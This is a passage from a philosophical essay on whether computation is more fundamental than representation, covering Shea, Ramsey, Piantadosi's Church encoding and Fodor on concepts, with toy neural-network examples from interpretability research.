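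He also argues that we understand how a machine can compute much better than how a physical state can be about something. He adds that computation explains how representations can have effects that make sense given their contents, since a machine's physical rules can mirror rules of logic.

Coelho Mollo uses a euro coin to address the worry that a mechanism's purpose depends on its history, which has no effect on what it does now. The coin counts as a coin because an authorised mint produced it, but a ticket machine accepts it because of its shape and weight. Similarly, history helps to determine which systems compute, while their present physical properties determine what they do.

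This strategy could become circular. Suppose designers kept the second robot arm because it grips whenever either side touches an object. This purpose favours the OR reading, but it also involves contact with objects, which Shagrir treats as the content of the voltages. A mechanist who uses purposes to choose between AND and OR has to show that those purposes don't already involve representation. Coelho Mollo can avoid the problem by not labelling the gate AND or OR, because its pattern of inputs and outputs is enough to make its states candidates for representing something.

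### What contents might explain

Nicholas Shea thinks that contents are real and that we need them to explain behaviour. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he accepts that we can describe the causes of behaviour in purely neural terms. But he argues that to understand why neural activity produces the behaviour it does, we need to know what that activity represents. The voltages in the second robot arm explain why it closes, but to explain why it usually ends up holding something, we also need to know that low voltages correlate with contact.

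Shea calls these relations exploitable. A state may correlate with something in the world, as the low voltage does with contact. A set of states may also share a structure with something, as the map in a rat's hippocampus does with the rat's surroundings. Such a relation fixes content only if the system's internal processes use it to achieve certain outcomes, such as those that evolution or learning has reinforced. Representation therefore requires both a role in processing and a relation to the world, and it exists whether or not anyone finds it helpful to mention it.

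In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan replies that Shea's contents are determinate only because of pragmatic considerations, and that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need them. Shea treats these as separate challenges in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* (2020), and they differ in force. Our interests might help us choose between "insect" and "food" as the content of the toad's state, but the correlation with insects would still explain how toads get fed.

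The charge that content is unnecessary is harder to answer. Egan's explanations already include facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes of light at several scales often mark the boundaries of objects. These facts play much the same explanatory role as Shea's correlations. Shea therefore has a strong case against anyone who explains success by internal steps alone, but a weaker one against Egan, whose disagreement with him is mostly about whether the relation to the world counts as content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* approaches the dispute through actual research, and proposes principles for identifying studies in which content helps to explain the results.

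Success may also be too narrow a test. Robert Rupert objects that Shea takes too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain, an objection Shea discusses in a 2021 reply to reviewers. If these sciences also explain things like reaction times, an argument about success covers only part of their work.

### Pumps and sponges

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks what a state would have to do to count as a representation at all before he asks what it represents. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, Tonneau (2011) recounts Ramsey's analogy of a biologist who claims to have found a pump in an organism. If the structure only absorbs a chemical and doesn't move it anywhere, it is a sponge, not a pump. Likewise, a brain state is a representation only if it does a job that we can recognise as representing.

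Ramsey thinks a state doesn't represent something merely by responding reliably to it, even if that is its purpose. The firing pin in a gun responds reliably to the trigger, and is designed to, but it doesn't represent the trigger. The low voltage in the robot arm seems no different, since it merely passes on the effect of contact. By this standard the voltage represents nothing, so an advocate of the semantic view must either deny that the gate computes or accept a much less demanding notion of representation. By the same standard, knowing only that curves activate a neuron in an image classifier wouldn't be enough to count the neuron as a representation.

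Ramsey more readily accepts states as representations when they belong to an internal model. On his view, a rat's map of a maze is a representation because it shares the maze's structure and the rat uses it in place of the maze to find its way. The map represents that maze because that is where the rat has to navigate. The circles in modular addition networks come closer to this standard than most features do, because moving around the circle mirrors counting up to the modulus. But the standard would exclude the extra circles that later layers hardly use.

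A system might multiply 23 by 57 through a series of additions, passing the intermediate results from one to the next as internal numerals. Ramsey argues that these numerals stand for numbers, but later doubts whether they play a representational role. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on internal representations of every kind, since maps and pictures represent only because people use them, and nobody inside the brain uses a state in that way. Ramsey answers that the system itself can use the state as part of a model, without a little person inside to interpret it.

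### Which kind of priority each view supports

These positions support different readings of the claim that computations are more fundamental:

| Position | Constitutive | Individuative | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagrir and Sprevak | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Piccinini and Dewhurst | Allows | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Cummins | Supports | Supports, relative to a target | Supports |
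| Egan | Supports in part | Denies for cognitive content | Supports |
| Coelho Mollo | Supports | Supports in part | Leaves open |
| Shea | Supports in part | Denies | Denies |
| Ramsey | Supports, but makes the dependence mutual | Denies | Denies for internal models |

Egan and Shea only partly support the constitutive reading. They think a state must play a role in processing to have content, but that this isn't sufficient. For Egan, content also depends on the explainer's interests, and for Shea, it also depends on a relation to the world. The entry for Ramsey follows Coelho Mollo, who reads Ramsey as defining representation and computation in terms of each other.

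None of these philosophers answers the question on its methodological reading, which is whether researchers should decompose a network's parameters before its activations. Coelho Mollo comes closest when he advises beginning with computation, but his advice is about how to build theories, not how to decompose networks.

The individuative reading has the least support, mainly because Egan, Shea and Ramsey all hold that something outside the system helps determine what its states represent. The reading would be most plausible for a system whose states have content that doesn't depend on its environment, such as one that represents only numbers and truth values.

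## Church encoding: building representations out of computation alone

Combinatory logic, which dates from the 1920s, contains no numbers, truth values or symbols for things in the world. It has two operations, which only copy, discard and regroup the expressions that follow them. In *The Computational Origin of Representation*, Piantadosi (2020) proposed that minds build their concepts out of something similar. Piantadosi, a psychologist, wanted to know how a child could learn basic logic without already having it. His proposal constructs representations from steps that mean nothing by themselves, so it is a good test of the constitutive and individuative readings.

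### Two rules

Logicians call the two operations K and S:

$$K\,x\,y \to x \qquad\qquad S\,x\,y\,z \to (x\,z)(y\,z)$$

Writing one expression next to another applies the first to the second. Expressions without brackets group from the left, so K x y means (K x) y. K keeps the first expression after it and discards the second. S applies each of the first two expressions after it to the third, then applies the first result to the second. Running a program means applying these rules until neither fits. An expression with too few arguments, such as (S K), stays as it is.

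Moses Schönfinkel invented combinatory logic to avoid variables, which are easy to confuse during substitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic* contrasts "Everybody reads him and Russell" with "Everybody reads himself and Russell", which mean very different things. In combinatory logic, the function $f(x) = x + 1$ becomes S + (K 1), with no $x$. Applying it to 7 gives

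$$S\,+\,(K\,1)\,7 \;\to\; (+\,7)(K\,1\,7) \;\to\; +\,7\,1$$

S and K are enough to write any program a computer can run. But this example still uses + and 1, which already have meanings. Church encoding, named after the logician Alonzo Church, replaces these too with expressions that interact in the same way.

In the usual encoding of logic, K is true and (S K) is false. K x y gives x, while S K x y reduces to K y (x y) and then to y. So true selects the first of two options and false selects the second. We can define "p and q" as p q false. If p is true, this selects q, and if p is false, it selects false.

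| p, q | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | K K (S K) → K | true |
| true, false | K (S K) (S K) → (S K) | false |
| false, true | (S K) K (S K) → K (S K) (K (S K)) → (S K) | false |
| false, false | (S K) (S K) (S K) → K (S K) ((S K) (S K)) → (S K) | false |

The operation can also be written using only S and K, as the term S S (K (K (S K))), which reduces to p q (S K) when applied to p and q.

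Now suppose we let K be false and (S K) be true. The reductions stay the same, but the same term computes "or":

| Inputs | Output | If K is true | If K is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, K | K | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| K, (S K) | (S K) | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| (S K), K | (S K) | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| (S K), (S K) | (S K) | false, false → false | true, true → true |

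This is the same ambiguity as the logic gate's, but without voltages. It also appears in Piantadosi's own encoding, where (K K) is true and K is false, so p q false computes "or" instead of "and". We can't tell which operation a formula computes without knowing how the terms it combines behave.

### Learning an encoding from relations

Piantadosi wrote a program, Churiso, that finds encodings automatically. Its input is a list of facts such as "the successor of winter is spring", written as (succ winter) → spring. The program has to assign each symbol a term so that the left side of every fact reduces to the right side. For this one fact, it could assign (K S) to succ, K to winter and S to spring, since K S K reduces to S. The task gets harder as facts are added, because each symbol's term must work in every fact that contains the symbol.

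Many encodings may fit the same facts, so Piantadosi prefers short and fast ones. His theory gives an encoding $h$ a prior probability proportional to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t(h)+l(h)}$$

where $t(h)$ is the number of steps it takes to reduce the facts and $l(h)$ is the number of combinators it contains. The time penalty also deals with programs that never stop. One that is still running after 1,000 steps has a weight of at most $(1/2)^{1000}$, so the search can abandon it without knowing whether it would eventually finish. Churiso simplifies this by assuming that the facts contain no errors and choosing the fastest encoding that fits them.

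This preference is essential because without it an encoding can fit any consistent set of facts without predicting new ones. Piantadosi sketches a proof that combinatory logic can encode any such set if we may also choose what it means to apply one term to another. The proof fits a polynomial through the facts, and he warns that such a polynomial can behave wildly on new cases. Unrestricted maps in causal abstraction have the same problem.

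One of his examples is grammatical number. The facts state that a marker followed by one item gives "singular", and that further items, up to four in all, give "plural". In the solution, "item" is the term S (S K), which we can abbreviate as A. Let I stand for (S K K), which returns whatever it receives. "Singular" is then S (K I) A, and "plural" is A A, which is short for S (S K) A. Adding an item to each gives

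$$S\,(K\,I)\,A\,A \to (K\,I\,A)(A\,A) \to I\,(A\,A) \to A\,A$$
$$S\,(S\,K)\,A\,A \to (S\,K\,A)(A\,A) \to K\,(A\,A)(A\,(A\,A)) \to A\,A$$

Adding a second item changes singular to plural, and adding more items leaves it plural. The encoding therefore gives the right answer for seven items or seven hundred, although the facts only went up to four. The terms behave like a rule with two states, even though nobody programmed one.

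Churiso also extended other sets of facts:

| Domain | Facts supplied | What the encoding added |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Successors of one, two and three | A new, larger term for each further number |
| Dominance | Most relations among four animals, *a* to *d* | *a* dominates *d*, but not the reverse |
| Magnetism | How two positive and two negative poles interact, and that *x* attracts one negative pole | *x* behaves like a positive pole in general |
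| Strings | How to process up to four a's followed by as many b's | The same rule for longer strings |

Other encodings, such as those for the seasons, rock-paper-scissors and a simplified map of Boston's subway, mainly stored what the program had been given. Churiso also found terms for conditionals, lists and recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. It was less suited to rote memory, and needed complicated terms to encode a list of five short English words. Its encoding for strings of a's and b's was not guaranteed to reject bad strings.

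Kinship shows how little the facts may require. In an encoding that Churiso found for the Obama family together with two other domains, Barack is S and "father" is (K S). This gives the right father for both daughters, but it gives Barack as everyone's father, including Michelle's:

$$K\,S\,\text{michelle} \to S$$

The term for "husband" also returns Barack for every input, so "father" and "husband" are different terms that compute the same function. Piantadosi presents this domain mainly as a way of storing relations, and with facts about a larger family the two words would compute different functions. But if a symbol's role determines its meaning, the two words hardly differ in meaning here.

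### Running the terms in a network

Every expression in combinatory logic is a tree, because it is either a single combinator or a pair of smaller expressions. A network that can store pairs and take them apart can therefore apply both rules. Piantadosi proposes doing this with tensor products, a method Paul Smolensky developed for representing structure in vectors.

For example, let (1, 0) mark the left position in a pair and (0, 1) the right. To store $x = (2, 1)$ on the left and $y = (0, 3)$ on the right, multiply each vector by the marker for its position and add the results:

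$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the left marker recovers $x$. If the network stores $K x y$ as $K$ paired with the pair $(x, y)$, it can apply $K$'s rule by taking the right half, $(x, y)$, and then the left half of that, $x$. To apply $S$'s rule, it recovers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and builds new pairs from them.

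In this scheme, each further level of nesting doubles the storage. *Concepts as plug & play devices* describes a compressed alternative but notes that its parts can be recovered only imperfectly, so errors could build up over a long reduction.

Piantadosi shows how a network could run an encoding, but leaves open how it would learn one by extracting facts from experience and searching for terms. The search is difficult even for an ordinary computer, since choosing among 100 candidate terms for each of five symbols gives ten billion combinations. Changing one fact may also change the whole encoding, whereas small changes in what we see usually cause small changes in perceptual representations. He knows of no good general solution to this problem, which is a serious obstacle to treating trained networks as Church encodings because their weights change in small steps.

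The proposal also needs more than rules, because a network must distinguish the vector for K from the vector for S to apply the right rule. So even here computation depends on vehicles, though not on what the vehicles represent, which fits the mechanistic view of computation.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi's theory is a version of conceptual role semantics, which holds that a mental symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, operations and uses. He quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who described learning words like "force", "mass" and "acceleration" in physics. Block learned how the new words relate to each other and to some old ones, and how to use them to calculate the right numbers. He never learned definitions of them in terms he already knew.

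Earlier versions of the theory were vague about what a role is. Piantadosi's version defines a term's role exactly, as what happens when the term combines with other terms. Under this version, a system can also follow a rule without having a concept of it. S and K always preserve the identity of the expressions they move around, but the system has no term for the identity function until it constructs one, such as (S K K).

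Computer arithmetic shows how a bit pattern's role in computation can narrow down its meaning. In the usual five-bit code for positive and negative numbers, 11011 stands for −5, and adding 1 gives 11100, or −4. If the patterns stand only for non-negative numbers, the same operation adds 1 to 27 and gives 28. Addition alone fits both readings, but an operation that tests whether a number is below zero would favour the first.

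### Who supplies the labels?

The experimenter supplies words like "winter" and "true" in Churiso's input. The search would give the same result if Piantadosi replaced every word with nonsense, but it would then be much less clear what the terms represent.

If we relabel winter as spring, spring as summer, summer as autumn and autumn as winter, every fact about which season follows which remains true. So the encoding's structure doesn't determine which term stands for winter. The same four terms could also stand for north, east, south and west, with "successor" meaning a quarter turn to the right.

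Logic has a similar symmetry. Suppose we give Churiso complete truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", and it finds an encoding that fits. If we swap the terms for true and false, and the terms for "and" and "or", all the facts still hold. The new encoding is exactly as long and as fast as the old one, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Adding a conditional, which selects one of two options, distinguishes the two encodings only if we already know that it means "if" and not "unless".

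The numbers are less ambiguous because their chain has a beginning, which gives each term a unique role as the first, the second and so on. Yet the chain as a whole could represent numbers, floors of a building or pages of a book. Roles can distinguish the states within an asymmetric system, but something else must determine what the system represents.

Piantadosi discusses a more extreme version of this problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock has enough physical states that we could match them to the steps of almost any bounded computation. Piantadosi follows David Chalmers in replying that a real computer has parts whose states combine and affect each other in the right ways, which a rock lacks. Piantadosi adds that we should say an object performs a computation only if this helps explain the object.

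This reply excludes rocks, but it doesn't settle which of two readings of the same working machine is correct. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* makes this objection to Chalmers, arguing that a computer's causal structure doesn't even determine which mathematics it computes. Its example is a machine that can be read as either adding or multiplying, as Cummins's adding machine can.

### If every role matters

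Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that conceptual role semantics leads to holism. If all of a concept's connections contribute to its meaning, two people who disagree about anything connected to cows don't have the same concept of a cow. Since no two people believe exactly the same things, people might never share a concept.

Piantadosi replies that a symbol may be defined by only a few relations. The terms for "and" and "or" may depend on each other but not on anything about animals. When Churiso learns several domains together and must give every symbol a different term, it may have to change the term for winter to avoid one already in use. Winter can still keep its place in the cycle, so its role need not change when its term does.

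However, this reply requires a distinction between relations that define a concept and mere facts about the world. W. V. Quine rejected that distinction, and Fodor and Lepore reject it too. Piantadosi defends it with an example from Fodor and Lepore. "Brown cow" gets its meaning from "brown" and "cow", but someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous although neither brown things nor cows are dangerous in general. If that belief were part of the meaning of "brown cow", its meaning would no longer come from its parts.

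Churiso found terms that satisfy all these facts by building the exception into "is dangerous". Piantadosi doubts that memory works this way, because learning that brown cows are harmless would then mean rebuilding a concept. He thinks a mind more likely looks up such facts in a separate memory, while "brown cows are brown" follows from the concepts themselves. This design is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which facts belong in the memory and which belong in the concepts. "Cows give milk", for example, could belong in either.

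One can instead give up exact sharing and say that two people's concepts are similar if their roles have a similar structure. This requires matching the concepts before comparing them, and sometimes the structure alone determines the match. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are 1 unit apart in one person's system, "dog" and "car" are 4 apart, and "cat" and "car" are 5 apart. In another person's system, P and Q are 5 apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 4 apart. The only match that preserves these distances pairs Q with "cat", R with "dog" and P with "car".

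If "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "car", we couldn't tell which was which. Structural similarity is therefore a good answer to holism when concepts have many uneven connections, as words in a natural language do. It doesn't help with perfectly symmetrical cases like the seasons.

### What ties a role to the world

Putnam also imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, "water" could play the same role in people's thinking on both planets, yet it refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. If meaning includes reference, a word's role in people's thinking can't fully determine its meaning.

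Block therefore favoured a two-factor version of the theory, with one factor internal and the other connecting concepts to the world. Piantadosi suspects that the example is about the English word "meaning" and not about how brains work. That may be a fair reply for a psychologist who wants to explain what happens inside a head. But the individuative reading concerns what a state represents, and water and XYZ are different things. On a two-factor theory, computation only partly determines what a state represents.

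Piantadosi takes more seriously the related worry that symbols defined by other symbols may never connect with anything else. A concept of a square could include facts about its edges and angles, and the fact that rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. He suggests that the visual system might carry out the rotation and return a symbol the rest of the mind can use. He admits that his theory doesn't yet explain this exchange. The exchange would link the symbols to actual squares, but only by adding causes outside the encoding, as the robot arm did for the logic gate.

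### Language models without reference

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to continue them convincingly. It has never seen a coconut, so its skill with the word wouldn't help it find one.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that this assumes reference is the key to meaning. We understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. We would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On their view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to or what coconuts look like, but it may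 have other parts of the concept's role.

They conclude that to decide whether a model has meanings, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, and that knowing its architecture, its training data or the task it learned isn't enough. They cite work in which text-only models recovered much of the geometry of colours, and other work that matched word vectors across languages without a dictionary. They don't claim that language models understand words as people do, and they think experience of acting and perceiving would probably enrich a model's concepts.

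Part of this dispute is about the word "meaning", since both sides agree that the octopus can't find the coconut. The evidence from geometry raises a more substantial problem, because in Piantadosi's theory a term's role is what it does to other terms, not how close it is to them. The two-layer linear networks showed that role and closeness need not match. Similar geometry is therefore evidence of similar roles only if later layers use it in similar ways. Interventions such as Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" test roles more directly, because researchers change a state and observe its effects.

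A conceptual role must also belong to something stable. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* uses a strict definition of compositionality, which requires a system to use the same representation of Sam in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and to combine the parts in the same way. Neural networks often entangle concepts in ways that would violate this requirement, although the paper cites recent studies that found representations that can be isolated. In Anthropic's "Spanish" experiment, for example, the state researchers changed did not have the full role of a person's concept of Spanish.

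## What a concept is, and where a network would have one

Someone with the concept of a dog can think about dogs, can usually recognise one, and can infer that a dog is an animal. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey suggested that putting computations before representations helps clarify this dispute, which he described as "computational vs. representational accounts". He named no philosopher or work on either side, and philosophers usually divide the positions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: mental representations, abilities and abstract objects.

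### A symbol, an ability or a meaning

Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On the representational view, each belief is a structured internal state with parts that stand for Dave, Cathy, Ben and being taller. Those parts are concepts, whose names philosophers write in capitals, as in TALLER. This would explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited stock of parts, and how a physical process can follow a line of reasoning. Jerry Fodor held this view, as do Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, who wrote an encyclopedia entry on concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the view as standard, and compares concepts to words on a page or data packets in a fibre-optic cable, which are also physical things that carry content.

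Daniel Dennett objected that people believe many things they have never represented to themselves. Most of us believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though we have never thought about it. Similarly, it may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even if nothing in the program has that content.

Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny held that concepts are abilities. The concept CAT, for instance, might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Dummett argued that inner symbols explain nothing. We can explain how someone understands a second language by saying that she translates it into her first. But if we say that she translates her first language into a mental one, we still have to explain how she understands that. Either she translates it into yet another language, and so on without end,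 or she understands it without translating, which we could have said about her first language.

This regress, like the regress of features that explain other features, can end in a computation, because the next layer's weights act on a hidden activation without having to understand it. Ending the regress removes one of the main reasons for rejecting mental representations.

Critics add that the ability view explains little about how thinking proceeds, and that inner representations may best explain the abilities. Ruth Millikan's view combines abilities and representations. Margolis and Laurence (2019) say in *Notes to Concepts* that they used to cite her as an ability theorist but now think she belongs with the representational view, because for her a concept is an ability to produce and use representations.

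Christopher Peacocke thinks concepts are abstract objects, namely the meanings that Gottlob Frege called senses. A sense is a way of thinking about something. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but learning that Orwell is Blair can be informative, while being told that Orwell is Orwell is not. Peacocke counts two concepts as different if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one.

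He has two objections to identifying concepts with mental representations. The same concept may have different representations in different people, and there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, whereas a mental representation has to be in somebody's mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that a concept can be a type of representation. The word "chair" is one type with many printed instances, and a type can also have no instances. They object in turn that it is hard to explain how a mind "grasps" an abstract object. Fodor added that if we can think of the number two in different ways, we should be able to think of a sense in different ways, so senses may not solve the problem they were introduced to solve.

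These views can be combined, for example by classifying mental representations according to the senses they express. Their proponents still disagree about what explains thought, not just about how to use the word "concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any disagreement could be made to look verbal by giving each side its own term, such as a different word for "good" for each moral theory.

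### Where Sharkey's contrast fits

Sharkey told Filan that parameter decomposition focuses more on computations than on their results. So when he refers to a computational account of concepts, he probably means one that starts from the steps a system carries out and treats its internal states as products of those steps.

None of the three options is an account of this kind. Senses are neither steps in a computation nor states. Fodor accepted both computation and representation, since he took thinking to be computation on mental symbols. The ability view seems closer to Sharkey's because it concerns what a thinker can do, but such an ability is more like a function than a computation, since two people could tell cats from dogs by quite different steps and still have the same ability.

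Sharkey's contrast fits better with the question of what gives a mental representation its content. Keil (2000), in a review of Fodor's 1998 book on concepts, explains that on conceptual role semantics, a symbol is the concept DOG partly because people infer it from other concepts, such as ROVER, and infer others from it. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor leans towards the opposite view, that meaning is reference and that a concept's content doesn't depend on its relations to other concepts. Both sides think that concepts are representations and that minds compute, but they disagree about whether the computation determines what the representations are about.

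Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, points out a difficulty for Fodor's combination. Computational properties are internal to a system, but carrying information about the world is a relation to something outside it, and no internal property can guarantee such a relation. So we need some other explanation of why a process that responds only to the internal form of symbols keeps track of what they are about. The logic gate in the robot arm raised the same problem.

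### Sorting triangles

Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004) argues against what he calls concept pragmatism, the view that having a concept is being able to sort the things it applies to, draw certain inferences with it, or both. One of his three arguments is that this view leads to holism. The other two concern what a concept must be like before anyone can sort or infer with it.

Someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG can still separate dogs from everything else, if dogs bark and nothing else does. We could find out which concept she is using by asking what she would do with a dog that never barked. This test doesn't work for TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, because every possible closed figure with three angles also has three sides, and vice versa. Yet someone could have one of these concepts without the other. Fodor concludes that only sorting *according to* the concept of a triangle shows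 that a person has it. Nobody can do that without already having the concept, so it is circular to define having a concept as being able to sort things.

Two small networks show what sorting leaves out. Each receives the number of angles, $a$, and the number of sides, $s$, of a polygon. The first computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, a-3), \quad h_3 = \max(0, a-4), \quad t = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3$$

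The value $t$ is 1 for a triangle and 0 for every other polygon. The second network has the same weights but applies them to $s$.

| Angles, sides | $t$ in the angle network | $t$ in the side network |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows don't describe any possible polygon, but a researcher can still give the networks those numbers. The researcher could also check the weights, since the angle network's weights on $s$ are all zero. We can therefore use the networks' computations to distinguish two ways of sorting that no collection of polygons could tell apart.

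Fodor might welcome this result. In a footnote, he suggests that having a criterion in mind involves a representation of that criterion which plays the right causal part in the sorting. The angle network fits this description because it uses a representation of the number of angles to sort. But whoever set up the inputs decided that one number would stand for angles and the other for sides. If we swapped what the two input channels measure, the angle network would become a side network with no change to its weights. We can tell from the computation that the networks use different criteria, but which criterion each one uses depends on something outside them.

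The example is also a problem for Sharkey's definition of a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism, because that definition is a sorting condition too. The two triangle detectors respond to exactly the same polygons, so we can't tell from their responses whether the feature is having three angles or having three sides. Testing more polygons couldn't settle this, although more data would resolve many similar ambiguities. Sharkey could reasonably reply that we should look at which inputs the weights read, but then the activating inputs no longer identify the feature by themselves.

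### Concepts combine better than skills do

Fodor's second argument concerns complex concepts. Anyone who can think about brown things and about cows can think about brown cows, presumably because the concept BROWN COW is made from BROWN and COW. If concepts were abilities to recognise things, the ability to recognise brown cows would have to be made from the ability to recognise brown things and the ability to recognise cows.

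Fodor argues that having a concept doesn't require being able to recognise its instances. Nobody can recognise every dog in all circumstances, so having the concept could at most require recognising good examples in favourable conditions. He invents a species called the Night-Flying Bluebird. Blue is easiest to see during the day, while night-fliers are easiest to spot at night. Perhaps the only reliable way to identify this bird is by a song it sings after dark, which doesn't help with recognising blue things or night-fliers in general. Someone could therefore be good at recognising blue things and night-fliers but hopeless at recognising the bird, and still have no difficulty thinking about it.

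This is a strong objection to treating concepts as recognition skills, but a weaker one to treating them as parts of a mechanism. Suppose a network has one detector for blue things, $b$, and another for night-fliers, $n$, and combines them with $\max(0, b + n - 1)$. If the first detector works only in daylight and the second only in the dark, they are never both 1, and the network never recognises the bird. The parts of the mechanism still combine properly, even though the recognition skills they support do not, because the combining step would output 1 if both detectors did.

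### Does inferring with a concept presuppose it?

Inference looks like a better basis for concepts such as AND, which nobody could learn to recognise by sight. Peacocke proposed that to have this concept, a thinker must find three kinds of inference compelling because of their form: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p and q separately to "p and q".

Fodor asks what "because" means here. If it means only that the form causes the thinker to accept the step, a reflex would meet the condition, and so would a rare disease that made people accept conjunctions whenever they accepted both halves. If it means that the form is the thinker's *reason*, she must already understand the premise as a conjunction, and so have the concept.

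Fodor also thinks that appealing to form can't avoid the circle. The logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" is "p and q", which still contains "and", so recognising it requires the concept of conjunction. Purely syntactic form doesn't contain the concept, but it doesn't make the inference valid either, because validity depends on what "and" means. Fodor accepts that rules of inference may define the word, but he denies that understanding it consists in following them, because one has to understand a premise before seeing what follows from it.

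*Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004) replies to Fodor that functional and computational definitions, which he himself pioneered, easily avoid this circularity. For example, with Church encoding, a machine can compute "and" by applying the rules for S and K, without having reasons or a prior concept of conjunction.

Fodor could answer that the machine doesn't understand "and", with some support, because the same reductions also fit "or". But Peacocke's condition removes this ambiguity because it concerns which statements a thinker *accepts*. Someone who accepts "p or q" need not accept p. If we can tell which of a system's states count as acceptance, perhaps because the system acts on them, its inferences can show that it is using "and". We would need an account of acceptance, but it wouldn't have to mention conjunction.

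The reflex is a harder case. A system that applied the three rules to new sentences and used the results in further reasoning would be doing much more than responding by reflex. Someone who thinks understanding consists in such processing will say that enough of it amounts to understanding. Fodor thinks no amount of it does, because understanding has to come first. This is his main disagreement with anyone who wants to derive concepts from computations. The circularity argument doesn't settle it, because that argument depends on the assumption that the reasons for an inference must involve a prior grasp of its premises.

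He himself proposes that having DOG is being able to think about dogs *as such*. Thinking about Granny's favourite animals is not enough, even if those animals happen to be dogs. Having AND is being able to think conjunctive thoughts. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* objects that his theory of content is open to the same criticisms as the sorting theories. The criticisms apply because, if TRIANGLE gets its content only from a connection with triangles, the same connection links it to trilaterals.

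In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn objects that Fodor's proposal is another form of pragmatism, because it defines a concept by an ability, the ability to think about something. Someone whose legs are paralysed has legs but can't walk, so having legs isn't the ability to walk. McGinn thinks concepts are likewise more basic than anything they enable us to do.

### Finding TRIANGLE in a network

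Where would the angle network have the concept TRIANGLE? Let $t$ feed two outputs, one for the shape's name and one for the claim that its angles add up to 180 degrees. The hidden activations for a triangle, a square and a pentagon are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). Their dot products with the direction (1, −2, 1) are 1, 0 and 0.

On the representational view, the best candidate for the concept TRIANGLE is the state $t = 1$, or the hidden activity along that direction. If a concept's role fixes its content, we also have to include the weights that detect triangles and the weights that use the result, because without them the state wouldn't be TRIANGLE. On the ability view, the concept is what the network can do with triangles, so it has no location inside the network. On Peacocke's view, the concept isn't in the network, and we can only ask whether the network meets the conditions for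 possessing it.

(One might object that this network is far too simple to have concepts. That is probably right, but the accounts would differ in the same ways about a larger one.)

Suppose a direction in the hidden layer encodes whether a polygon is a triangle, and we set all the weights that read from that layer to zero. An observer can still decode whether the polygon is a triangle, but the network can no longer name triangles or infer anything about them. Sharkey asks in a footnote whether a feature is present if one can read it linearly from the activations, and whether it is still present if one can only read it nonlinearly. Nonlinear readability would be far too weak a condition here, because the input $a$ already determines whether the polygon is a triangle, so the concept would be present before the network had computed anything.

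The obvious remedy is to require use, as the constitutive reading does. Williams and colleagues come close to this when they define a representation as a part whose function is to carry information that guides behaviour. But a part can have a function it can't perform, like McGinn's paralysed legs. If the network had learned to use the direction and someone then cut the connection, one could say that it still has a representation of triangles but can't currently use it. This would be much less plausible if the network had never used the direction.

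**Rescaling a neuron can change the direction without changing the outputs.** If we double the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, its activation for a triangle becomes 2 instead of 1, and the direction that picks out triangles becomes (0.5, −2, 1), but the outputs stay the same. If the concept were the direction itself, the original and rescaled networks would have different concepts. This is Peacocke's worry that mental representations are too fine-grained. The reply about types applies here too, since the two directions can be instances of one type.

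That reply needs a rule for deciding which states belong to the same type. The rule can't be based on the states' coordinates, because those differ between networks. It has to appeal to what the states do or what they stand for, so someone who thinks concepts are directions still needs a theory of role or reference to say when two networks share a concept.

**Competence without a matching direction.** Another network gives the sum of a polygon's interior angles with a single hidden neuron:

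$$h = \max(0, a-2), \qquad y = 180h$$

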